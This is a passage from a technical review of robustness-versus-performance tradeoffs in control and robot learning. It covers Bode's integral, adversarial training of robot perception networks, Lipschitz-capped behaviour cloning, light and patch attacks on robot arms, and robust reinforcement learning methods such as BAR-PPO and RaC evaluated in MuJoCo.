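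### How these frontiers differ from Bode's integral

Each of these tradeoffs holds for a particular plant, class of controllers and set of disturbances or errors. A stronger actuator or a better sensor moves the frontier, as the table of actuator strengths shows, and allowing more controllers can also move it. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* cites a result by Agarwal and colleagues on adaptive controllers that measure the full state of a known linear plant. Under bounded adversarial disturbances, such a controller's total cost exceeds that of the best fixed linear controller, chosen with hindsight, by an amount that grows more slowly than time. Over a long run, one adaptive controller can therefore nearly match K = 0.79 under random noise and do at least about as well as K = 1.2 against an adversary. It performs worse while it is still adapting, which has little effect on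 the long-run average, but a short attack could exploit that period.

For the scalar plant, Bode's integral, the average of ln|S| over all frequencies, equals ln 1.2 for every stabilizing gain, so it is the same at both ends of the frontier. The gain changes only how ln|S| is distributed over frequencies. At K = 0.8, |S| rises from 0.33 for constant disturbances to 1.57 at the Nyquist frequency, and at K = 1.2 it rises from 0.2 to 2.2. K = 1.2 has the best worst-case cost but the higher sensitivity peak. It also tolerates a smaller increase in loop gain before the loop becomes unstable, 83% compared with 175% for K = 0.8.

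The frontier also depends on what the designer penalizes. With no penalty on control effort, K = 1.2 would minimize both the average and the worst-case cost, and the frontier would shrink to a single point. The average of ln|S| would still be ln 1.2.

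## Adversarial training in robot learning

Theory gives the best controller for a linear plant but not for a robot that steers by camera images or laser scans, so the evidence that robustness reduces such a robot's performance comes from experiments. The strongest early evidence is in two studies by Mathias Lechner and colleagues.

### Gestures and laser scans on a physical robot

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) trained two networks for a four-wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network classifies the person's gesture in a camera image as "enable", "disable" or "idle". Once the robot is enabled, the other turns a laser scan of 541 distances into one of seven motor commands, such as "forward" or "left backward".

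During adversarial training of the gesture network, an attacker could change each colour value of a pixel by up to 1 or 2 of its 255 steps, too little for people to see. The robot then went through seven scenarios, including one in direct sunlight and one with the person wearing a surgical mask.

| Attack size in training | Accuracy on training images, under attack | Accuracy on clean validation images | Gestures misread by the robot |
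|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% (no attack) | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 step | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 steps | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

The last network lost clean accuracy without becoming robust. About 45% of the images show "idle", so a network that always predicted "idle" would have scored higher than this one under any attack. One likely reason for the lack of robustness is that the team retrained only the last few layers of a network built for ordinary photographs, which left the earlier layers as easy to attack as before.

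For the laser network, the team specified sets of scans for which it must never command a forward movement. At safety level 1, a set contains scans in which three neighbouring rays in front of the robot measure at most 20 cm and all others at most 3 m. Level 2 requires only one short ray, and level 3 also raises the limit for the other rays to 4 m. The training method computes an upper bound on the network's worst error over each whole set, so it can prove that the network complies.

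| Safety level | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

An attacker could make the standard network drive forward when a large object was 10 cm ahead. The other three networks were immune to this attack, but only the standard network completed every scenario.

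Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error. A transient error is an isolated wrong output among correct ones for nearly identical inputs, a systematic error affects all inputs, and a conditional error affects one region of inputs. They classify the gesture network's mistakes as transient because they occurred across all the scenarios. The laser network's errors were conditional, since at levels 1 and 2 they occurred only while the robot was moving forward, close to the forbidden region.

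Their theorem states that after such training, the expected error is at least as large outside the specified sets as inside them. The proof assumes that the overall training error stays above the error limit for those sets, and it doesn't compare the results with standard training. It therefore doesn't show that safety requires lower accuracy.

At levels 1 and 2, the laser network fits its 2,705 training scans about as well as the standard network and does worse only on new scans, which suggests that limited data is the cause. At level 3, it cannot fit even the training scans. The upper bound may contribute, because it can overestimate the true worst case and so penalize networks that already comply.

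A simple rule added to the standard network would make the policy safer with the same accuracy on these data. The rule would replace any forward command with "stay" whenever the scan belongs to a forbidden set, so the policy would satisfy level 3 by design. If, as the paper assumes, no training example contradicts the safety sets, the rule cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one. On the robot, it would change the standard network's behaviour only when an object is within 20 cm in front. If a scenario required driving forward from such a position, the specification itself would prevent it. The team did not test such a rule.

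### Newer training methods

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained 456 networks for gesture recognition, laser navigation and simulated driving to test whether five improvements in method would change the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. The improvements were larger networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches), smoother activation functions, a stronger penalty on large weights, and adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights during training.

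In the driving task, a network predicts the road's curvature from camera images. Most networks with standard training completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions without leaving the road. None of the networks trained against the larger attacks drove safely, although the largest convolutional network and the transformer did better than the others. Adversarial training also caused more crashes in autumn and night conditions, which were absent from the training data. The study counted crashes only without an attack, so these runs show how adversarial training worsens normal driving but not whether it helps under attack. They also show that the car and camera allow accurate driving when nobody interferes with the images.

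For laser navigation, the team tested a theory that, to fit data smoothly, a network needs roughly as many parameters as the number of training examples times the number of inputs. Here that is 2,705 × 541, or about 1.5 million. Increasing the network from 0.36 to 5.7 million parameters raised validation accuracy at safety level 2 only from 76.3% to 78.5%, compared with 85.2% for the largest network without a safety requirement. Too few parameters are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the lower accuracy under the safety requirement.

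The gesture recognition experiment gave a different result. This time the team retrained all layers, allowed attacks of up to 8 colour steps, and collected 459 new test images.

| Network (parameters) | Training | Clean test accuracy | Validation accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (24 million) | Standard | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | Attacks up to 4 steps | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| ResNet152 (58 million) | Up to 8 steps, weight perturbation | 41.7% | 44.2% |
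| ViT-Small (22 million) | Standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Large (304 million) | Standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | Up to 8 steps | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| ViT-Large | Up to 8 steps, weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The ResNet152 scores are almost identical to those of a network that always predicts "idle", so its training had collapsed. The large transformer, trained with the same images and attack size, became robust and was slightly more accurate on clean images than after standard training. The other networks' much larger losses in accuracy were therefore due to inadequate training, if the choice of network counts as part of training.

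The paper's abstract states that the lost nominal accuracy outweighs the improved robustness "by an order of magnitude", but the paper does not calculate that ratio. Its introduction compares the accuracy lost through adversarial training with the single-digit gains from the newer methods. Even by that comparison, the level 2 laser network lost about 7 points and gained about 2 from its greater size, so the loss was only about three times the gain.

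For gestures, by contrast, the best robust network is 5 points less accurate on clean images than the best standard one but 89 points more accurate under attack. If the validation results carry over to the test images, the robust network is the better choice once an attacker alters more than about 6% of the images. Its accuracy may still be too low for a robot, since Lechner and colleagues estimate from the first study that acceptable behaviour requires a validation accuracy above 90%.

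### A loss without a feedback loop

The gesture network classifies a fixed set of images, and its output for one image does not affect which image comes next. The task has no loop transfer function, sensitivity function or unstable pole, so Bode's integral cannot explain the loss of accuracy. The same loss is well known in ordinary machine learning. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a tradeoff between robustness and nominal performance as a basic problem of adversarial training, and proposes constraints on the training problem to limit the drop in nominal performance.

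Accuracy and robustness probably do not have to conflict for these gestures either. People do not notice changes of 2 colour steps, so they would read the clean and altered images the same way. The images therefore contain enough information for both goals, which leaves the network, the data and the training method as possible causes.

Driving and laser following involve feedback, so a limit set by the plant could add to the loss in these tasks. Neither study calculated a bound for the plant or tested a robust classical controller on the same task. Their results therefore provide no evidence that the plant caused any of the loss.

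### A cap on how fast the action can change

Adversarial training is one way to make a policy robust. Another is to limit how much the policy's action can change when its observation changes, as Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) did in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*. The policy's global Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in action to change in observation over all pairs of observations. In a multilayer network, this constant is at most the product of one factor per layer, each calculated from that layer's weights. A penalty during training keeps this product below a chosen cap.

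Each policy learned to imitate the recorded actions of an expert policy, a method called behaviour cloning. The policies controlled three simulated walking or hopping robots and CartPole, a simulated pendulum on a cart. "Worst case" in the table means the lowest of the average returns under three kinds of observation noise, two of them produced by trained attackers.

| Task | No noise, uncapped | No noise, capped | Worst case, uncapped | Worst case, capped |
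|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,340 | 3,330 | 889 | 1,094 |
| Walker2D | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5,399 | 5,313 | 2,348 | 3,548 |
| CartPole | 483 | 473 | 186 | 207 |

The cap raised the worst-case return by between 11% and 63%, and lowered the return without noise by at most about 2%. A rival method, which uses an adversary to train the policy to act similarly in similar states, barely improved the worst case in any task. A stronger attacker than those tested might lower the returns further.

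Wu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much return a capped policy can lose. For CartPole, with the cap and noise in the table, the bound is at least twice the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. The bound also applies to a single policy and does not show whether a better one exists for the same plant.

They found that a cap set too high has little effect, while a cap set too low can keep the return steady under noise but reduce it without noise. They attribute this loss to imitation errors, since a policy that must react weakly cannot copy an expert that reacts strongly.

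On an unstable plant, a low cap can also reduce robustness. In the plant x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) + u(k) + w(k) from earlier sections, suppose the gain K acts on a sensor reading that is wrong by at most 1. For gains between 0.2 and 1.2, the sensor error alone can move the state by up to K/(K − 0.2), which grows as K decreases.

| Gain K | Average cost without sensor error | Largest deviation from sensor error |
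|---|---|---|
| 0.79 (lowest average cost) | 1.95 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 5.74 | 3.0 |

With a cap of 0.2 or less, no policy, linear or nonlinear, that acts only on the current reading can stabilize this plant. Without control, two different states move apart by 20% per step, and the capped policy cannot pull them back together. On a stable plant, a weaker response does reduce the effect of sensor error. The walking robots also fall over without control, so they probably need a minimum cap too, but the study did not calculate one.

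### Robot arms in 2026

Tests on physical robots are still uncommon. Many of the adversarial defences for robot control listed in the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) were evaluated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Two studies from 2026 used physical arms controlled by vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, attacked such an arm with a coloured spotlight. The arm had to pick up a red or a blue ball of the same shape, as instructed. To make the model robust, they randomly varied the colours and sharpness of its training images instead of searching for the worst lighting, which would take more computation. The table shows success rates over 80 trials for SmolVLA, the smaller of two models.

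| Training images | Normal light | Spotlight attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Hue and other properties varied | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Other properties varied, hue fixed | 95.0% | 88.8% |

When the training images varied in hue, the arm picked the wrong colour in 90% of its failures. A large enough shift in hue turns a red ball blue, so the model learned to ignore colour. When hue was held constant, the model did better than the undefended one even in normal light. The robot, cameras and demonstrations were the same, so the earlier loss came from the choice of perturbations, not from the plant. For the other model, π0.5, holding hue constant raised success under attack from 18.8% to 55.0%, but the change in normal light, from 47.5% to 51.3%, was within the margin of error.

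The other study, *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), attacked an arm with printed patches in view of its cameras. Average success on four tasks fell from 68.0% to 20.3%, and adversarial training raised it to 48.5%. Adding weight changes learned from adversarial training on two other tasks worked nearly as well, at 45.8%. The paper does not report how the defended arm performed without a patch, so these trials cannot show whether the defenses reduced nominal performance.

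In simulation, the same kind of adversarial training lowered clean success by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. With 500 runs per condition, differences this small could be due to chance. On one set of tasks, success under attack rose from 22.2% to 96.2%, or to 85.4% when the attacker designed new patches against the defended model. Another model, trained against one kind of patch, succeeded in 60.4% of runs with that kind but in only 2.8% with a different kind. A defence trained to resist both kinds raised these figures to 74.6% and 73.0%. Its clean success was 79.0%, compared with 79.2% for the undefended model.

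## Simulated walking robots: a tradeoff that shrank with better training

The studies of physical robots did not determine whether a better policy existed for the same hardware. In a simulator, researchers can train many policies on the same plant, with the same sensors and the same limit on observation perturbations. If one policy outperforms another both with and without an attack, the plant cannot be the reason the other does worse.

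Li and colleagues made this comparison for four robots in the MuJoCo simulator: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and the four-legged Ant. The robots are rewarded mainly for moving forward. Adversarial training lowered the return measured without an attack by 32% to 72%, but a different training method avoided most of this loss.

### When the best policy is also robust

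Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward for each step and a discount factor for later rewards. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a state-adversarial Markov decision process by adding an adversary that changes only the policy's observations. For each state s, the adversary may show the policy any reading in a set B(s).

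A robust policy is optimal if, from every starting state, no other policy has a higher return against its own strongest adversary. The paper proves that such a policy does not always exist. Suppose a plant jumps at random between two states. The reward is 1 for taking action 1 in the first state or action 2 in the second, and 0 otherwise. With correct readings, a policy can earn 1 per step. An adversary that can show the same reading in both states limits every policy to an average of 0.5. Always taking action 1 is then best from the first state, and always taking action 2 is best from the second, so no policy is best from both.

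For this kind of perturbation, the fall from 1 to 0.5 is a limit set by the plant. As with the balanced stick, it arises because an adversary can make two situations that need different commands look identical.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) excludes such cases by assuming that no permitted perturbation changes which action is best. A follow-up, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), builds this assumption into the decision process by letting the adversary show only readings from states that have the same best action as the true state. The ordinary optimal policy then still chooses the best action under attack and loses no reward. No policy can get more reward under its strongest attack than without one, so no other policy can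 do better under attack.

The result follows entirely from the assumption. The 2024 paper reports that few states in real environments violate it, which is plausible for Q-learning, where the policy usually chooses from a short list of actions. But a walking robot's motor commands can take any value within a range, and the best command normally changes a little whenever the state does, so almost no perturbation satisfies the assumption exactly. The MuJoCo experiments also let the adversary shift every reading by up to a fixed amount, whether or not this changes the best action. The theorem therefore does not prove that these robots can be robust without losing performance.

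### How adversarial training can stop too early

Li and colleagues argue that adversarial training can fail even when the assumption holds. They prove that it converges to a stationary policy, where small changes no longer raise the return, but this policy may not be the best one. The proof requires smoothness and convexity conditions that they acknowledge deep networks may not meet.

Their example has a poor state, a good state and two actions, "work" and "rest". In the poor state, working gives a reward of -0.45 and has a 30% chance of moving the plant to the good state, while resting gives -0.1 and almost always keeps the plant in the poor state. In the good state, both actions give 0.5, but working has an 80% chance of keeping the plant there, while resting almost always sends it back. Rewards are discounted by 10% per step. The adversary may show either reading in either state. Working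 is best in both states, so the assumption holds.

| Action in the poor state | Action in the good state | Return without attack | Return under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Rest | Work | 0.22 | −2.09 |
| Rest | Rest | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Work | Rest | −2.09 | −2.09 |

Suppose training starts with a policy that always rests. Under ordinary training, the policy first learns to work in the good state, which raises the return to 0.22, and then learns to work in the poor state as well. The first step fails under adversarial training because as soon as the policy works more often in the good state than in the poor one, the adversary swaps the readings, and the policy works in the wrong state. Working slightly more often in both states also lowers the return at first, so the policy does not change.

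Every gradual path from always resting to always working has this problem, because the probability of working after a "poor" reading has to pass 34%. At that point, if the adversary always shows that reading, the return is −0.94, which is lower than at the start. In this example, about a third of the initial policies end up at a policy with a low return.

Li and colleagues infer that, in general, the strongest adversary lowers the training objective a lot for fragile policies and only a little for insensitive ones. This leaves valleys between the good policies, they argue, and gradient ascent stops at a robust policy with a low return. The example proves that this can happen, but not that it explains the results for a robot controlled by a neural network. It also differs from the robot tasks because ordinary training finds a perfectly robust policy in the example but fragile ones on the robots.

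### A weaker adversary

To make the valleys shallower, Li and colleagues train against a weaker adversary. It looks for the reading that changes the policy's behaviour most, instead of the one that lowers the return most. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(a) · ln[p(a)/q(a)],

where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of action a after the true and the false reading. If the policy adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to a mean command, this equals the squared shift in the mean divided by 2σ². The policy then trains for a high return under this attack.

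A theorem in the paper links the two adversaries. For small perturbations, an attack that follows the gradient of the return lowers the return by at least an amount proportional to the KL divergence it causes. The theorem does not prove the converse, that every large change in behaviour lowers the return.

The complete method, BAR-PPO, minimizes the ordinary training loss plus κ times the loss under the weaker attack. It builds on PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. In the two-state example, the weaker adversary swaps the readings whenever the policy treats the states differently. Training against it alone always reaches the best policy, because the swap only exchanges the roles of the two readings. But adding the ordinary loss would trap the policy again if κ were between about 0.14 and 7, a range that includes the values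 used in the main robot experiments, 0.3 and 1. The example therefore cannot explain why combining the two losses works well on robots.

### Results for the four robots

The comparison includes three older methods. SA-PPO, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced with the state-adversarial process, trains on correct readings but penalizes the policy if a false reading could change its behaviour. RADIAL-PPO minimizes an upper bound on the training loss over all permitted readings. WocaR-PPO estimates the worst return that could follow each action and favours actions with a high estimate.

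Li and colleagues trained 17 agents with each method and tested them all under four attacks, including random noise. For each method, they then selected the median agent based on returns with and without attacks, and tested it under two more attacks that train an adversary against that agent's policy. One of these comes from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which also proposed alternating between training a policy and training its adversary. The table shows average returns over 50 runs, without an attack and under the most harmful of the six attacks.

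| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Strongest adversary | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
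| BAR-PPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

On HalfCheetah, training against the strongest adversary reduced the natural return by 72%, and BAR-PPO avoided 94% of that loss. On Ant it avoided 90% of the corresponding loss, and on the other two robots its natural return was higher than that of ordinary training. BAR-PPO also had the highest worst-case return on every robot, but on Ant its natural return of 5,024 was lower than SA-PPO's 5,367, which was almost as high as that of ordinary training.

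The 72% loss also makes the tradeoff look worse than it was with the methods already available. SA-PPO and WocaR-PPO outperformed training against the strongest adversary on both measures for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant.

Another result for Hopper points to poor training. The policy trained against the strongest adversary earned a return of 2,101 without an attack and 3,156 under one of the attacks. That attack and the policy together form another policy, which acts on the true reading, so a much better policy for normal conditions existed than the one training found.

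BAR-PPO makes two changes to plain adversarial training, and Li and colleagues also tested each one separately. The table shows results for the two robots with the largest losses. Two of the values are calculated from published percentages.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversary | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| Strongest adversary plus ordinary training | 4,997 / about 1,090 | about 5,390 / 1,185 |
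| Weaker adversary | 3,619 / 3,337 | 3,647 / 2,659 |
| Weaker adversary plus ordinary training | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Adding ordinary training restored the natural return but did not improve the worst case against the strongest adversary. The weaker adversary accounts for most of the gain in robustness.

A fifth robot, Humanoid, has 348 sensor readings and 17 motor commands. Training against the strongest adversary reduced its natural return from 5,227 to 551, while BAR-PPO raised it to 6,615. Under the worst of four attacks, BAR-PPO reached 6,031 and SA-PPO reached 5,889. These tests left out the two attacks that train an adversary, which were the most harmful to BAR-PPO on three of the other four robots.

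### What the remaining gap could mean

Every method had the same plant, sensors and permitted perturbation. Policies with much higher natural returns and better measured robustness existed under these conditions, so most of the natural return lost with plain adversarial training was due to shortcomings in the training.

The evidence is stronger for the natural return than for the robust return, because researchers can measure the former directly, while an attack only shows that the true worst case is at least that bad. On Ant, BAR-PPO kept a return of at least 4,171 under the first four attacks, but the two attacks with trained adversaries lowered it to 2,825, and a stronger attack might lower it further. The return of the policy trained against the strongest adversary varied much less, between 1,648 and 2,026 under all six attacks. That policy might therefore hold up better against an untried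 attack, although nothing in the results suggests that this would justify its low natural return.

BAR-PPO still shows a tradeoff when the designer changes κ.

| κ | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,151 / 959 | 4,672 / 1,615 | 5,133 / 749 | 5,596 / 439 |
| 0.3 | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,669 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,557 / 1,413 |
| 1.0 | 3,636 / 1,083 | 4,401 / 3,254 | 3,843 / 3,436 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

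On HalfCheetah and Ant, a larger κ lowers the natural return and raises the worst-case return. These results resemble a frontier, though other policies might do better on both measures. For every robot, at least one policy in this table beats the ordinary PPO policy on both, so ordinary training had not reached the frontier. On Hopper, κ = 0.1 does worse on both measures than κ = 0.3, which is also a sign of poor training.

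The remaining differences on HalfCheetah and Ant could come from a plant limit, a frontier or a further training shortfall. Li and colleagues did not derive a lower bound on how much return every policy must lose under the permitted perturbations, and these robots have no counterpart to the Riccati equation that would give the best policy for comparison. The networks also acted only on the current reading. A policy with memory could compare successive readings, as a Kalman filter does, and might detect some of the false ones.

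### Robustness as a constraint

BAR-PPO and the older methods require the designer to choose the weight on robustness by trial and error. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) adjusts this weight during training. The designer specifies what share of its return a policy may lose under attack, such as 20%. The weight increases while the estimated loss exceeds this share and decreases otherwise.

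The method estimates the loss with an upper bound, because computing the strongest attack at every step would take too long. The simplest version is

J − J_wc ≤ 2·R_max/(1 − γ)² · D,

where J and J_wc are the returns without an attack and under the strongest one, R_max is the largest possible reward in one step and γ is the discount factor. D is the average total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities with true and false readings, which ranges from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D is 20,000·R_max, while two returns can differ by at most 200·R_max. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below 1%. In practice, Andam and colleagues estimate R_max from recent runs, rescale the gradients and drop a term for the change between successive policies, so the trained policy may exceed the permitted loss.

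They tested three of the robots with the same perturbation sizes as Li and colleagues, using 2,328 trained attackers for each method and robot. RaC, short for "Robustness as a Constraint", marks the versions that set the weight automatically. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial limit the loss under attack, while RaC-Mono requires the worst-case return to keep improving.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
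|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty, fixed weight | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL with SA penalty | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR with SA penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

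On each robot, a version with an automatic weight had the highest worst-case return, but no single version was best on all three. On Hopper, RaC-SA was worse than the fixed SA penalty on both measures.

If the simulated robots in the two studies are identical, RaC-SA on HalfCheetah and RaC-Radial on Walker2d beat BAR-PPO's median agents on both measures. RaC-SA lost less than 4% of its return under the worst attack. Part of the gap that BAR-PPO left would then also be due to inadequate training, since a single better policy is enough to show that one exists. These figures do not show that RaC is a better training method than BAR-PPO, because Andam and colleagues report the agent that did best under attack instead of the median agent.

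Changing the permitted loss gave similar evidence. With a limit of 10% on HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial kept a return of only 888 under one type of attack, while RaC-SA kept 4,476. The plant was the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference.

Hopper is the most likely of these robots to have a substantial plant limit. No method in either study kept its worst-case return on Hopper above 1,487, although some policies earned more than 3,600 without an attack. But neither study proved that such a limit exists.

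### A ratio taken from H-infinity control

An overly strong adversary can also spoil training when it pushes the robot instead of changing its readings. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, reward the adversary for a high value of

(total cost)/(total squared force),

with later steps discounted. Taking the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, so the adversary gains from a stronger push only if the cost rises by a larger percentage than the squared force.

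The square of the H-infinity norm is the largest ratio of cost to squared force that any disturbance can produce. In a linear loop that starts at rest, doubling the force quadruples both the cost and the squared force, so the ratio depends only on the pattern of the pushes, not their size. If there is some cost even without a push, the ratio is highest for very small pushes. The algorithm reduces this effect by adding 1 to both denominators in the gradient. Lee and Lee stress that their method gives no H-infinity guarantee, because it uses the ratio for one trained adversary instead of the maximum over all disturbances.

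The researchers trained 20 policies with each method on two simulated pendulums on carts and tested them with and without a constant sideways force. Without the force, the new method's average cost on a double pendulum was 0.08, about a thirtieth of the cost after ordinary training. With a force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8% of runs under the new method, compared with 54% to 100% under the five main alternatives. At a force of 6, beyond the training range, it fell in 78% of runs, compared with 87% to 100% under the alternatives.

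The lower cost when no force was applied shows that ordinary training had fallen well short of the best policy, so the policy could still become more robust without performing worse under normal conditions.

On a single pendulum, the new method did not help. Its average cost without a force was 1.91, compared with 0.61 for ordinary training and 0.59 for an older method whose adversary maximizes the cost. At the largest force, the average costs were 34.1, 28.8 and 28.5, respectively. Results varied enough between training runs that chance could explain the new method's disadvantage relative to the best alternative.

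Both tasks give the policy the full state and use a quadratic cost, apart from a penalty when the double pendulum falls. The pendulums are also almost linear near upright. LQR and H-infinity controllers would therefore be natural benchmarks, but Lee and Lee compare only learned policies.
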